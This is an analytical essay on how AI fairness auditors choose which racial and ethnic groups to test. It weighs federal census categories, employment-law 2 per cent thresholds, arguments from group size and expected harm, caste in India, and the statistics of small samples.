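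Researchers who explain their list usually cite the available data, an official benchmark or the Census Bureau's categories. *Bias of AI-generated content* is unusual in saying outright that it chose the largest groups. More often, size is at most implied. OpenAI's four groups, for instance, are the four largest in the US when Hispanic people are counted as a group. This could mean that OpenAI ranked groups by population, but larger groups also tend to have more survey responses and published statistics, so an auditor looking only for usable data could easily choose the same four.

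Auditors have selected White, Black and Asian people for different reasons. The researchers who audited AI-written news chose these groups by ranking groups in the census. Hu and colleagues, who worked with hospital notes, and Sun and colleagues chose them because they had too little data on anyone else.

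## The argument from official authority

Fagan and colleagues gave one reason for their racial groups, which was that the Census Bureau uses them. Other auditors who start from a federal list probably have something similar in mind. Set out in full, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Audits need a shared list of groups, because it is hard to compare results that use different lists.
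2. The federal list is the best shared list available. It is public, the government has tested it on a large scale, people choose their own category, and agencies use it to enforce civil rights law.
3. Auditors should therefore use the federal list.

The argument is strongest for audits that depend on outside figures. Van der Linden and colleagues, for example, needed to compare the models' output with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures on real workers, which come in federal categories. An auditor who designed better categories would have had no figures to use for that comparison.

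An official list of groups also limits how far an auditor can manipulate the results. A company that chooses its own groups can pick the ones its system treats equally, or merge two groups after seeing the results. New York's hiring rule makes this harder by naming seven categories in advance.

The argument from official authority justifies using the government's categories, but it doesn't justify testing only some of them. OMB's (2024) notice announcing the latest version of Directive 15 describes its categories as a minimum set for every federal agency that collects data on race. An auditor who followed the directive consistently would test Native Americans, Pacific Islanders and Hispanic people as well as White, Black and Asian people. Testing only the last three groups requires a separate reason for leaving out the rest, such as population size or a lack of data.

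### What each version of Directive 15 was for

The directive's legal basis is a paperwork law, the 1942 Federal Reports Act. According to the National Academies, the act required the government to review its forms to standardize classifications, avoid duplication and reduce the burden on the people filling them in. Agencies needed a standard on race only later, when civil rights laws gave them new enforcement duties, because they could hardly compare evidence of discrimination if each sorted people differently.

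The first version of Directive No. 15, from 1977, covered civil rights compliance reports, the administration of programmes and grants, and statistics, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026). OMB revised the directive in 1997, after years of criticism that its categories no longer reflected the country's diversity, and again in 2024.

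| | 1977 | 1997 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial categories | American Indian or Alaskan Native; Asian or Pacific Islander; Black; White | The same, but with Asian people and Pacific Islanders in separate categories | The five from 1997, plus Hispanic or Latino and Middle Eastern or North African, in one list |
| Hispanic origin | A separate ethnic category | A separate ethnic category | One of the seven categories |
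| People of mixed origin | One category, the one that best matches how their community sees them | May choose more than one race | May choose more than one category |
| Detail within categories | Optional | Optional | Required, unless OMB grants an exemption |

OMB says the directive has always aimed to make data on race comparable across federal datasets and to improve their quality by having agencies collect them consistently. Like the Census Bureau, OMB rejects a biological definition of race, and in its 2024 notice it calls the categories "sociopolitical constructs".

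That statement barely weakens the argument, which doesn't depend on the categories being facts of nature. People can compare results using partly arbitrary categories, provided everyone draws the boundaries in the same place. But if the categories are tools, their authority depends on their purpose, and an auditor has to ask whether the audit shares it. An audit of a US hiring tool roughly does, but the connection is much weaker for a chatbot with users all over the world.

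### Whether the federal list is comparable and tested

The first premise seems right. Abdu and colleagues found 14 category schemes in 24 papers, and nobody can combine results from so many schemes into a general picture. It is less clear whether the federal list would solve the problem, because both the list and the way the Census Bureau applies it change.

The share of Hispanic people recorded as White fell from 64 per cent in 2010 to 16 per cent in 2021, after the Census Bureau changed its question design and coding, according to KFF, a health policy research organization. Both figures are official, so the result of an audit can depend on which one it uses as a benchmark. If a model generates 1,000 Hispanic people and describes 400 of them as White, that is 240 too few by the 2010 figure and 240 too many by the 2021 figure.

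The official labels also change. Qi and colleagues combined Asian voters with Pacific Islanders, a grouping that was official in 1977 but that OMB abandoned in 1997. Repeating a comparison based on "census categories" therefore requires knowing which version of the directive the auditor used and the year of the statistics.

The official categories are probably among the most thoroughly tested of any category scheme. The Census Bureau began looking into a combined question on race and ethnicity in 2008 and tried one alongside the 2010 census. The Congressional Research Service reports that people were more likely to answer it than a separate question on Hispanic origin. In 2015 the Bureau ran a larger test with a sample of 1.2 million housing units and re-interviewed about 75,000 cases to learn how people understood the questions and preferred to identify. A working group of federal staff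 then drew on this research for the 2024 revision, and the public submitted more than 20,000 comments.

Most of this work, however, supports the 2024 list, while auditors mostly use categories closer to the 1997 list it was meant to improve on. The tests also measured how well people could answer a form. They did not measure, and did not need to measure, whether the seven categories capture the differences in treatment that audits are meant to detect.

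Some critics think the Bureau did too little testing even for the 2024 list. A critique published by UT Austin (2023) argues that a combined question treats race, ethnicity, nationality and ancestry as the same thing, and that some Latinos cannot tell which one the question is about. It adds that people of Middle Eastern or North African origin can be of any race, so the Bureau should have tested that category as an ethnicity. Some people who commented on OMB's proposal feared that many Afro-Latinos would mark only "Hispanic or Latino" and be left out of the Black total. This matters for audits because a Black Hispanic applicant may face discrimination on both grounds. New York's seven categories already have the same defect.

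### Objections from fairness research and the Supreme Court

In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna and colleagues (2019) object that researchers treat race as a fixed attribute and adopt racial categories without asking how those categories came about. Hanna and colleagues also want researchers to decide which aspect of race a test needs, such as the race a person reports or the race other people see.

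The directive's history supports the first complaint. Iranian Americans were classified as White under the federal standard in 2023 and had a separate category in 2024, though they had not changed. A researcher who treats the label as a fixed attribute will miss such reclassifications.

Self-identification makes sense in a census, where an official would otherwise decide a person's race, but it is a weaker reason to use the census list when auditing a résumé screener, which never receives the applicant's answer. The 1977 rule, which classified people of mixed origin by how their community saw them, in some ways suits a paired-prompt test better. The 1997 version prefers self-identification but still lets an observer record someone's race where that is more practical.

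Hanna and colleagues argue that researchers should think harder about what a racial category stands for in a given test, not that they should stop measuring race. An auditor could accept this and still use federal labels, as long as the auditor states whether "Asian" means people who call themselves Asian or people whose names a model associates with Asian people.

The Supreme Court criticized similar categories for different reasons. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), it ruled the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina unlawful. Both universities tracked the make-up of their classes using six groups: Asian, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, Hispanic, White, African-American and Native American. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, called these categories "imprecise in many ways". He considered "Asian" too broad,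 because a university could offset a shortage of South Asian students with East Asian ones, and he described "Hispanic" as arbitrary or undefined. The list also had gaps. When a justice asked how North Carolina classified applicants from countries such as Jordan, Iraq, Iran and Egypt, its lawyer did not know.

Justice Gorsuch, in a concurring opinion, traced the categories to federal officials in the 1970s who worked without advice from anthropologists or other experts. He also quoted the original directive's warning against interpreting its classifications as scientific.

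The Court's criticism of the racial categories applies to any test that relies on them, including an AI audit, even though the case was about whether universities could use race in admissions. An audit does not admit or hire anyone, and the ruling did not forbid measuring disparities. If a model rated Indian names highly and Vietnamese names poorly, an auditor who tested only "Asian" names would see just the average. The Court's complaints about "Asian" and about Middle Eastern applicants are therefore reasons for auditors to use more categories, and more specific ones. OMB's 2024 revision, published nine months after the ruling, partly addresses both complaints by adding a Middle Eastern or North African category and requiring more detailed data. It does less about the complaint that "Hispanic" is arbitrary.

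### Why auditors still need some categories

One reply to these objections is that official categories have real effects, however officials first drew them up. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* points out that some federal grant programmes for tribes allocate money according to the census category American Indian or Alaska Native. Changes to census questions also tend to spread to other federal data collections, including those on health. The five races of the 1997 standard appear in the hospital notes that Hu and colleagues studied and, with Hispanic people added, on the form that employers send to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. A model trained on such records can learn to associate the labels with other information in the records.

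This is a good reason to include the official groups in an audit, but not to limit the audit to them. People also treat Arab, Vietnamese or Brazilian applicants as members of groups, whether or not a form lists those groups.

The other reply is that nobody can find a disparity between groups without first naming the groups. The Federation of American Scientists warns that, without data on race, the United States could not measure who is getting sick and dying at higher rates. Likewise, Gao and colleagues could detect GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for White names only because they had sorted the names by race. Even Benthall and Haynes, who would rather infer groups from patterns of segregation than use official ones, accept that ignoring race leaves inequality unmeasured.

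This second reply is hard to dispute, but it shows only that auditors need some list. The case for the federal list still depends on two practical advantages, the shared labels and the supply of statistics, and both have become less secure since 2025.

### Delays to the 2024 standard

The 2024 standard originally gave agencies until September 2025 to submit plans for adopting it and until March 2029 to comply fully. OMB (2025) moved the first deadline to March 2026 and the second to 28 September 2029. In March 2026, OMB postponed the deadline for plans by another year but did not change the other deadlines. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, whose employer form supplies New York's categories, must also submit a plan, so the delay may affect how soon the city's audits could include a Middle Eastern or North African group.

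In November 2024 the Census Bureau was preparing to use the combined question in both the American Community Survey and the 2030 census (Census Bureau, 2024). A notice in December 2025 proposed starting with the survey in 2027, but the follow-up notice in May 2026 omitted that plan, as The Census Project's *Follow-up FRN on the ACS and Puerto Rico Community Survey* (2026) pointed out. A supplement dated 11 May states that the survey will use the 1997 standards instead. The League of Women Voters objected that the public notice did not mention the change.

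The Bureau had confirmed the original plan to Talking Points Memo a month earlier. Neither the Bureau nor OMB answered the outlet's questions about the reversal. Meghan Maury-Fox, who served on the committee that helped create the new standard, said the decision felt political because the Bureau had been testing the question for more than a decade and was ready to use it.

Conservative groups have openly opposed the 2024 standard. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB's current director, Russ Vought, published an attack on the standard two weeks after the Bureau's change. The think tank argues that the more finely a government sorts people by race, the more grievances and race-based programmes it creates. The Supreme Court made almost the opposite complaint, that "Asian" was too broad. It is unclear whether OMB shares the think tank's reasoning.

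"The official categories" can now mean either of two lists. The 2024 list is the standard in force, and new federal data collections have had to follow it since March 2024, but the largest sources of statistics still use the 1997 list. An auditor who needs a benchmark therefore has little choice but to use the older categories. In a paired-prompt test, the auditor invents the candidates and can use the newer categories.

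### The proposal to drop race from the 2030 census

On 10 September 2026, the Census Bureau proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the census. Its main reason, given in *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), is that the Constitution gives the census only one purpose, which is to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states. The Bureau argues that a count for this purpose should be "colorblind" and that race is an immaterial characteristic. The ban would cover the main census form and any other questionnaire used for the count. A separate part of the proposal would exclude noncitizens without green cards from the totals that determine each state's seats.

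The Bureau also gives practical reasons for dropping the questions. It says that collecting demographic data puts people's privacy at risk and that dropping the questions would improve response rates, according to *Millions wouldn’t be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn’t be gathered* (Schneider, 2026). *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) adds that the Bureau expects to rely more on records the government already holds, which would reduce the need for some questions.

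The constitutional point is correct, since dividing up House seats requires only a total for each state. But every census since the first in 1790 has asked about race in some form, and governments use the answers for much else. The practical reasons fit less well with the rest of the proposal. It allows for a question on immigration status, and the Bureau's own research before 2020 found that even a simpler question about citizenship would lead fewer people to complete the form. Twenty-six senators make this point in a letter published by Senator Angus King's office in *King, Colleagues Defend "Clear Meaning of the Constitution" From Proposed Census Change* (2026). On privacy, Schneider notes that the administration had just banned protections that the Bureau adopted for the 2020 census.

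Most of the nearly 150,000 public comments opposed the proposed rule, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). In one analysis of the first 52,424 published comments, 86 per cent opposed the rule and 88 per cent discussed the race questions. People who object are more likely to comment, so these figures don't measure public opinion as a poll would. Lisa Murkowski was the only Republican to sign the senators' letter. In the House, 153 Democrats wrote against the rule and 45 Republicans wrote in favour.

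Some of the opposition comes from business. The Insights Association's *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026) says the change would "hobble" market research and create risks for the industries that depend on it.

The comment period closed on 2 November, and at the start of December the rule was still a proposal. The Bureau must send Congress the topics for the 2030 census by 1 April 2027 and the questions a year later, according to Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the changes. Lawsuits are likely if the rule goes ahead. A new administration taking office in January 2029 could also reverse it, as NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) notes, though that would leave little more than a year before the count.

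### What auditors would lose

Paired-prompt tests and New York's compliance audits would lose little, because neither needs population figures.

Audits that compare a model's output with official statistics would lose more, even if those statistics come from other surveys. The proposal lets the American Community Survey and other federal surveys keep asking about race. But surveys reach only some households, and some groups answer less often than others. Statisticians correct for this by giving more weight to each response from an underrepresented group, until the group's total matches a trusted figure, usually from the census. Hands Off Our Census says that nearly every other survey relies on the census in this way.

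According to the senators, the Bureau wrote in its own regulatory filing that the rule "deteriorates the accuracy" of statistics including cancer, poverty and unemployment rates. Auditors use some of these statistics as benchmarks, as in *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins*. If the weights no longer match the real population, a model could appear biased because the benchmark is wrong.

The American Community Survey would remain the best substitute for the census question. It goes to 3.5 million housing units a year, according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), a civil rights coalition. That is plenty to estimate the national shares of White, Hispanic, Black and Asian people, so an auditor who only wants to know which groups are largest could use the survey instead.

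The survey covers small groups less well. People who are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander alone make up 0.2 per cent of the population, which implies roughly 7,000 of those 3.5 million addresses, or about 140 per state on average. In *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026), Terri Ann Lowenthal, a census consultant and former congressional staff director, told Axios that the survey's data on race are not fine-grained enough for enforcing civil rights laws. Auditors of a local hiring or housing tool would have the same difficulty.

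The Bureau could fill part of the gap by taking people's race from government records, but Contreras reports that it has not explained how it would produce detailed counts this way. Civil rights advocates object that the government would then have more say over a person's race than the person does. This objection applies less to records that contain people's own earlier answers. Without new answers, though, the counts could miss changes in how people identify. An auditor ranking groups by census share in 2035 would have to rely on either the records or people's answers from 2020.

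## The argument from size

An auditor who tests only some of the groups on the federal list needs a reason other than the list, because following it consistently would mean testing them all. The most natural reason is size. A flaw that affects a larger group harms more people, and nobody has the time or money to test everything, so the largest groups should come first.

### Size and expected harm

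The argument is easier to examine as a formula:

expected harm = group size × exposure to the system × excess error rate × severity

Exposure is the share of the group that the system makes decisions about in a given period. The excess error rate is how much more often the system makes errors for this group than for the group with the lowest error rate. Severity is how much one error harms the person, measured on the same scale for every group.

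All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented group | People | Exposure | Excess error rate | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 40,000,000 | 1% | 0.5 points | 1 | 2,000 |
| Small group, treated the same | 2,000,000 | 1% | 0.5 points | 1 | 100 |
| Small group, more exposed and worse served | 2,000,000 | 5% | 6 points | 1 | 6,000 |

For the large group, the system makes decisions on 400,000 people (1 per cent of 40 million) and makes 2,000 extra errors (0.5 per cent of 400,000). If the small group differs only in size, it suffers a twentieth of the harm and the argument holds. But in the last row the small group has five times the exposure and twelve times the excess error rate. Together these multiply its harm by 60, while its smaller size divides it by 20, so it suffers three times as much harm as the large group.

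Exposure can easily vary that much. A tool that screens job applicants for hospitals in Alaska makes decisions about a far larger share of Alaska Natives than of Americans overall. Excess error rates may also tend to be higher for small groups, because developers have less data on them. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) warns that automated hiring tools rely on data that don't sufficiently reflect all workers. US government tests of face recognition found especially high false-match rates for American Indians. The pattern isn't universal, though. In the audit by Fagan and colleagues, most models rated Native Hawaiians, the smallest group, as the most likely to help someone.

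An auditor knows a group's size before the audit starts, but usually not its excess error rate, which the audit is supposed to measure. Ranking groups by size is a reasonable way to begin when nothing is known about the other three factors, but it is hard to defend once there is any evidence that a smaller group is more exposed or worse served.

The formula also gives zero for whichever group the system treats best. Auditors often expect that group to be White people and include them as a point of comparison, not because of their number. The next largest groups are Hispanic and then Black people, so the argument from size doesn't support choosing White, Black and Asian people either.

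Testing another group also takes work, and how much depends on the kind of audit. In a compliance audit, the employer has already collected the data, so calculating one more ratio takes a moment. In a paired-prompt test like the one by Gao and colleagues, adding a third set of names would increase the number of questions by half, however large or small that group's share of the population. The added expense would probably be small for most companies that build these systems. Finding suitable names can be harder than running the extra questions.

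### The 2 per cent rules in employment law

US employment law has a version of the argument that uses a minimum group size instead of a ranking. In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines explain how employers should check their hiring for "adverse impact", a substantially lower selection rate for one race, sex or ethnic group.

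EEOC's *Documentation of impact and validity evidence* (2016), the record-keeping section of the guidelines, says employers should look for adverse impact at least once a year on each group that makes up at least 2 per cent of the local labour force or 2 per cent of the "applicable workforce". EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, the official commentary, explains that the "applicable workforce" means applicants for hiring and the employer's existing staff for promotions. An employer can therefore skip a group in hiring only if the group makes up less than 2 per cent of both the local labour force and the applicants.

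New York City's Local Law 144 has a similar threshold, but the two rules differ in what they measure and what they still require.

| | Federal guidelines | New York City's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent of what | The local labour force, or the applicants or staff | The data used for the audit |
| What the threshold allows | No adverse-impact finding for the group | No impact ratio for the group |
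| What is still required | Employers with more than 100 staff keep records on the group | The employer publishes the group's number and selection rate |
| Reason for the exemption | Less paperwork | The auditor has to supply one in each case |

Suppose Native Americans are 10 per cent of a city's workers but only 1 per cent of a company's applicants, because the company has a reputation for turning them away. Under the federal guidelines the company still has to check its selection rate for Native Americans, but an auditor following New York's rule could leave them out of the ratios. The federal agencies noted in EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* that a bad reputation may discourage some groups from applying, and that an employer could then escape scrutiny because of its own discrimination.

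According to the same notice, the agencies added the 2 per cent rule in response to public comments on a draft and President Carter's instruction to keep paperwork to the minimum needed for effective regulation. They did not argue that flaws affecting small groups matter less, or present the threshold as a statistical safeguard. The guidelines deal with unreliably small numbers separately.

The agencies' worked example shows why small groups can matter. An employer hires 60 per cent of White applicants, 51 per cent of Black applicants, 48 per cent of Hispanic applicants and 45 per cent of American Indian applicants. Dividing the other rates by the White rate gives ratios of 85, 80 and 75 per cent, so only the American Indian applicants fall below the four-fifths threshold. The example assumes that every group makes up more than 2 per cent of the local labour force. If American Indians were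 1 per cent of both the labour force and the applicants, the employer would not be required to make the comparison.

Neither rule supports testing only White, Black and Asian people. A 2 per cent threshold applied to the whole US population, with Hispanic people as a group, would keep White, Hispanic, Black, Asian and multiracial people and drop Native Americans and Pacific Islanders.

Whether a group meets a threshold also depends on how broad the categories are. The guidelines as published by the EEOC (2024) still count Pacific Islanders as Asian, as the 1977 version of Directive 15 did. An employer can therefore satisfy the guidelines without looking at Pacific Islanders separately, even where they are numerous.

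### The federal rule in 2026

The Trump administration is trying to remove the guidelines altogether. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they are unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The dispute is over "disparate impact", the legal principle that an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a group, even if the exclusion is unintentional. The office argued that the guidelines allow liability for unequal effects alone and push employers to make decisions based on race. In its view, the law should cover only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

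Other agencies have acted on the same view. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets the rules for federal hiring, removed references to the guidelines from those rules on 31 July. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* attributes the change to the Justice Department's opinion and describes its practical effect on private employers as limited. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also given up discrimination cases based on disparate impact.

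The EEOC listed the repeal of the guidelines among its plans for the coming year, though National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) cautions that such a list states an intention and does not change the law. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the agency has explained very little of its reasoning. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has now sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the decades-old hiring guidelines, which is under review. Until the repeal is complete, the 2 per cent rule remains in place for private employers, but they have little reason to expect the federal government to enforce it.

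The EEOC may also stop collecting the data behind many of these comparisons. On 21 July it voted 2–1 to propose ending the EEO-1, the employer form that supplies New York's seven categories. According to *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026), the agency considers the data unnecessary for enforcing discrimination law and too burdensome to collect. New York could keep using the categories, but no federal form would then require them.

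Repealing the guidelines would leave the Civil Rights Act in force, including its disparate-impact provisions. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that these provisions remain one of the few ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring until Congress passes new laws. The Act sets no minimum size for a group. Repeal would remove the federal rule that lets employers skip groups below 2 per cent, along with the advice to check the others.

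### Share of which population?

The federal guidelines use a group's share of the local labour force, while many AI auditors use its share of the national population. The two can be very different. In the 2020 census, people who reported only American Indian or Alaska Native were 1.1 per cent of the US population but about 15 per cent of Alaska's, second only to White people. Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders were 0.2 per cent of the country and about 11 per cent of Hawaii, or 27 per cent including those who also reported another race. Black people were under 2 per cent of Hawaii's population, so a strict 2 per cent rule based on state population would drop them there and keep Pacific Islanders.

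A company's applicants can also differ from the local population. In the made-up data that New York's regulator uses to illustrate its rule, Pacific Islanders are 4.6 per cent of applicants and Native Americans 1.6 per cent, although Native Americans outnumber Pacific Islanders nationally. The people who apply to a company are the relevant population for measuring how much harm its screening tool does. The number of applicants from each group already reflects both the group's size and how likely its members are to apply.

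A chatbot has users all over the world, and the United States has only about 4 per cent of the world's population. People the US census would call Asian are more than half of humanity, so they would come first in a worldwide ranking, but the category would be too broad to be of much use. Researchers often don't say which population they mean. Of the 211 papers on language models that Sen and colleagues reviewed, 36 per cent defined no target population and 42 per cent studied the United States.

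The categories also differ from country to country. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) compiles census figures on race or ethnicity for five countries as part of a test of AI-written characters. The table shows four of these countries, with shares rounded to whole numbers unless they are below 1 per cent.

| Country | Largest | Second | Third | Other categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
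| United States | White 58% | Hispanic 19% | Black 12% | Asian 6%, Two or More Races 4%, three others below 1% each |
| Brazil | Parda (brown or mixed) 45% | White 43% | Black 10% | Indigenous 0.6%, Amarela (of East Asian origin) 0.4% |
| South Africa | Black African 82% | Coloured 8% | White 7% | Indian or Asian 3% |
| England and Wales | White 82% | Asian 9% | Black 4% | Mixed 3%, Other 2% |

White, Black and Asian are the three largest groups only in England and Wales, where "Asian" mostly means people of South Asian origin. In Brazil, the same selection would leave out the largest group, mixed-race (pardo) people, and include the smallest, people of East Asian origin. South Africa's second-largest group is Coloured, an official category for people of mostly mixed ancestry that has no equivalent on the US list.

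The fifth country, Canada, shows another weakness of thresholds. Its census divides "visible minorities" into fairly narrow categories, and eight of them each make up less than 2 per cent of the population, including Arab (1.9 per cent), Latin American (1.6) and Korean (0.6). An auditor who dropped all eight for being small would leave out 7.8 per cent of the population, more than by dropping South Asians, the largest visible minority at 7.1 per cent.

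### When a population share is a justified target

Zheng and colleagues ask what could justify comparing a model's output with a population. They had six models each invent a US chief executive 30 times. Depending on the model, between 77 and 100 per cent of the characters were women. Whether this is too many depends on the target chosen, which cannot be determined from the output. Women are 33.0 per cent of actual US chief executives and 49.8 per cent of the US population, and a rule of equal shares for men and women would give 50 per cent.

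The paper breaks the choice of a target into four steps:

1. Decide what the test is about and what the output is for.
2. Identify the population whose representation matters and defend that choice.
3. Decide how to divide representation among its members.
4. Find categories and data that measure the result.

Zheng and colleagues choose the residents of the country named in the prompt as the reference group for characters in ordinary stories. They reject the people who currently hold the job, because that group reflects past barriers to education and promotion as well as discrimination. They say a test of how well a model simulates the real workforce could use the job's current holders instead. That exception would apply to the audit by van der Linden and colleagues only if the goal were to match the workforce.

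At the third step, Zheng and colleagues give every resident equal weight, so each group's target is its share of the population. They object to giving every category an equal share because each member of a small group would then have more weight than each member of a large one, and because splitting a category in two would raise the total share of the people in it.

The choice greatly affects the results. The researchers generated 51,840 texts set in twelve countries or regions and measured the distance between the characters and the population on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Averaged over race, religion and sexual orientation, the six models scored between 0.508 and 0.606, while a model that matched the population exactly would score no more than about 0.03 by chance. Switching to equal categories changed the distance in individual comparisons by 0.28 to 0.36 on average,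 depending on the model. The prompts were in English and told the models to state each character's race, religion and other attributes, so the results may not apply to what models write without those instructions.

This is probably the best defence of using population shares in an audit, but it doesn't support dropping small groups. The US target includes all eight categories, down to Pacific Islanders at 0.19 per cent. Zheng and colleagues use size to decide how often a group should appear, which is a separate question from which groups to examine.

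An overall score weighted by population is a poor way to detect how a model treats small groups. By the paper's formula, a model that never produced a Pacific Islander but otherwise matched the US racial target would score about 0.001, while one that never produced a non-Hispanic White person would score about 0.38. Someone who read only the overall score would think the first model was almost perfect, so an auditor who uses population weights also needs to report each group separately.

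Zheng and colleagues also stress that distance from a target is not the same as harm. They say an auditor needs an account of exposure, mechanism and magnitude to establish harm, and population shares provide none of these.

### Caste, a division US categories do not name

India is one of the twelve places in the study, but Zheng and colleagues set no target for race or ethnicity there. They had suitable figures only for sex and religion. Caste, a hereditary ranking that still affects marriage, work and housing, is one of the most important social divisions in India. US categories don't include caste, so an Indian Brahmin, from the group traditionally ranked highest, and a Dalit, from the castes once treated as "untouchable", are both classified as Asian.

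India's 2011 census counted about 201 million people in the Scheduled Castes, the official category that covers most Dalits. That is more than the roughly 192 million non-Hispanic White people counted in the 2020 US census.

For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhury and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write more than 7,200 stories about events such as weddings in India, then compared the characters' castes and religions with Indian census data. The model greatly overrepresented the dominant groups, and prompts that encouraged more diversity had only limited and inconsistent effects. GPT-4 Turbo is now old, and newer models may behave differently. But an audit that compared White, Black and Asian characters would miss this bias in any model, because it would count nearly all the characters as Asian.

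People can be exposed to a chatbot without using it, because an employer or landlord may use one to assess them. This weakens a possible defense of the argument from size, that Dalits are less exposed because they are poorer on average and may use chatbots less.

If anything, the example of caste supports ranking groups by size but undermines the way this is usually done. Auditors who ranked groups by the number of people affected, and whose systems had users in India, would have to consider caste well before some of the groups on the US list, but they would notice it only if they looked beyond that list.

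### What auditors owe to each person

Some people would reject ranking groups by size, however carefully an auditor measured it. They think fairness is owed to each person, so if a faulty tool turns an applicant away, she has the same complaint whether her group has two million members or forty million.

The formula can express this view if expected harm is divided by group size. Size then cancels out, leaving exposure × excess error rate × severity, which is the harm an average member can expect. In the table of invented numbers, members of the large group and members of the small group that is treated the same face an identical risk, even though the groups' total harms differ by a factor of 20. Each member of the worse-served small group faces 60 times that risk.

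Giving every person equal weight supports unequal shares of characters but the same standard of accuracy for every group. Zheng and colleagues use this principle to set targets for shares of characters in proportion to population. These shares must add up to 100 per cent, so if one group appears more often, others must appear less. Accuracy is not limited in this way, and a developer can often reduce errors for Pacific Islanders without increasing them for anyone else.

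A similar disagreement came up in 1978. Some employers argued that a test that screened out minorities was acceptable as long as their overall hiring figures were balanced. Employee representatives replied that rights are individual, and that hiring some minority applicants does not justify discriminating against others. The agencies decided generally not to spend limited resources on employers whose overall figures were good. But they did not claim that rejected applicants had suffered no wrong, and those applicants could still complain to an agency or go to court.

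The practical reply to the individual view is that every audit must stop somewhere. This is true, because auditors can divide people by race, ancestry, caste, language, religion and any combination of these, and they can't afford to test every resulting group. But the stopping point doesn't have to depend on a group's size. Auditors could just as well stop when testing another group would cost more than the likely harm justifies. Under that rule, a small group with high exposure to the system would come before a large one that rarely encounters it.

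Size is still a sensible tiebreaker when an auditor has no other information, as long as the count covers the people the system affects. An audit that stops at a few groups can also acknowledge the others. Employers in New York already have to publish figures for any category they leave out of the ratios, and an academic audit could at least name the groups it did not test.

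## The argument from measurement: small samples, names and photographs

Even auditors who want to test small groups may have too little data on them, and can argue that leaving a group out is better than publishing a result that is mostly chance. An unreliable result can make a fair system look biased or a biased one look fair. Testing many tiny groups also produces false alarms. If an auditor accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm in each test, testing 20 groups that a system treats identically will produce one false alarm on average.

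Federal agencies adopted their 2 per cent rule to reduce paperwork. The argument that small samples give unreliable numbers is more common in research. In *To which reference class do you belong?* (2024), Rutherford, Wolfers and colleagues looked for racial bias in statistical models of what a normal brain scan looks like. They dropped one dataset's category for Native Americans and Alaska Natives because it was too small to stand alone and did not fit into any other category. Their tests covered White, Black and Asian people.

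### How many people a random sample reaches

Suppose an auditor draws a random sample of 1,000 US residents and measures how often a system gets each group's cases wrong. The approximate 95 per cent margin of error for one group is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the group's error rate and n is the number of people from that group in the sample. If the auditor repeated the audit many times, the measured rate would fall within this margin of the true rate about 95 per cent of the time. The table assumes a true error rate of 30 per cent for every group and uses the 2020 census shares for people of one race alone.

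| Group | People in a sample of 1,000 | Margin | Random sample needed for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 616 | ±4 points | 520 |
| Black | 124 | ±8 points | 2,600 |
| Asian | 60 | ±12 points | 5,400 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 11 | ±27 points | 29,000 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 2 | meaningless | 160,000 |

For a margin of ±5 points, the auditor needs 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05², or about 323 people, from any group. The last column shows how large a random sample has to be to contain that many. For two Pacific Islanders, the formula gives ±64 points, a margin wide enough to include error rates below zero.

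A gap between two groups is less certain than either group's rate, and the smaller group accounts for most of the uncertainty. In this sample, the margin of error on the gap between White and Asian people is 12.1 points. Doubling the number of White people would reduce it only to 11.9.

A random sample of 1,000 people contains too few American Indians or Pacific Islanders to support conclusions about them. But sample size doesn't justify testing Asian people and leaving out Hispanic people, because the same sample contains about 187 Hispanic people if the auditor counts them as a group. Their margin of error is ±7 points, smaller than the margin for Black or Asian people.

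### What to do when the counts are small

The simple formula fails for small groups because the auditor has to use the measured error rate in place of the true one. With two people and a true error rate of 30 per cent, there is a 49 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.7) that the system makes no errors. The measured error rate and the margin of error are then both zero, so the auditor would report perfect accuracy with complete certainty.

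Statisticians often use the Wilson interval instead, which contains every true rate that would make the observed count reasonably likely. For x errors among n people, its midpoint is (x + 1.92) / (n + 3.84), roughly the error rate the auditor would get by adding two errors and two correct results to the data. The addition pulls extreme rates towards 50%.

| Errors observed | Simple formula | Wilson interval |
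|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 people | 0% to 0% | 0% to 66% |
| 3 of 11 people | 1% to 54% | 10% to 57% |
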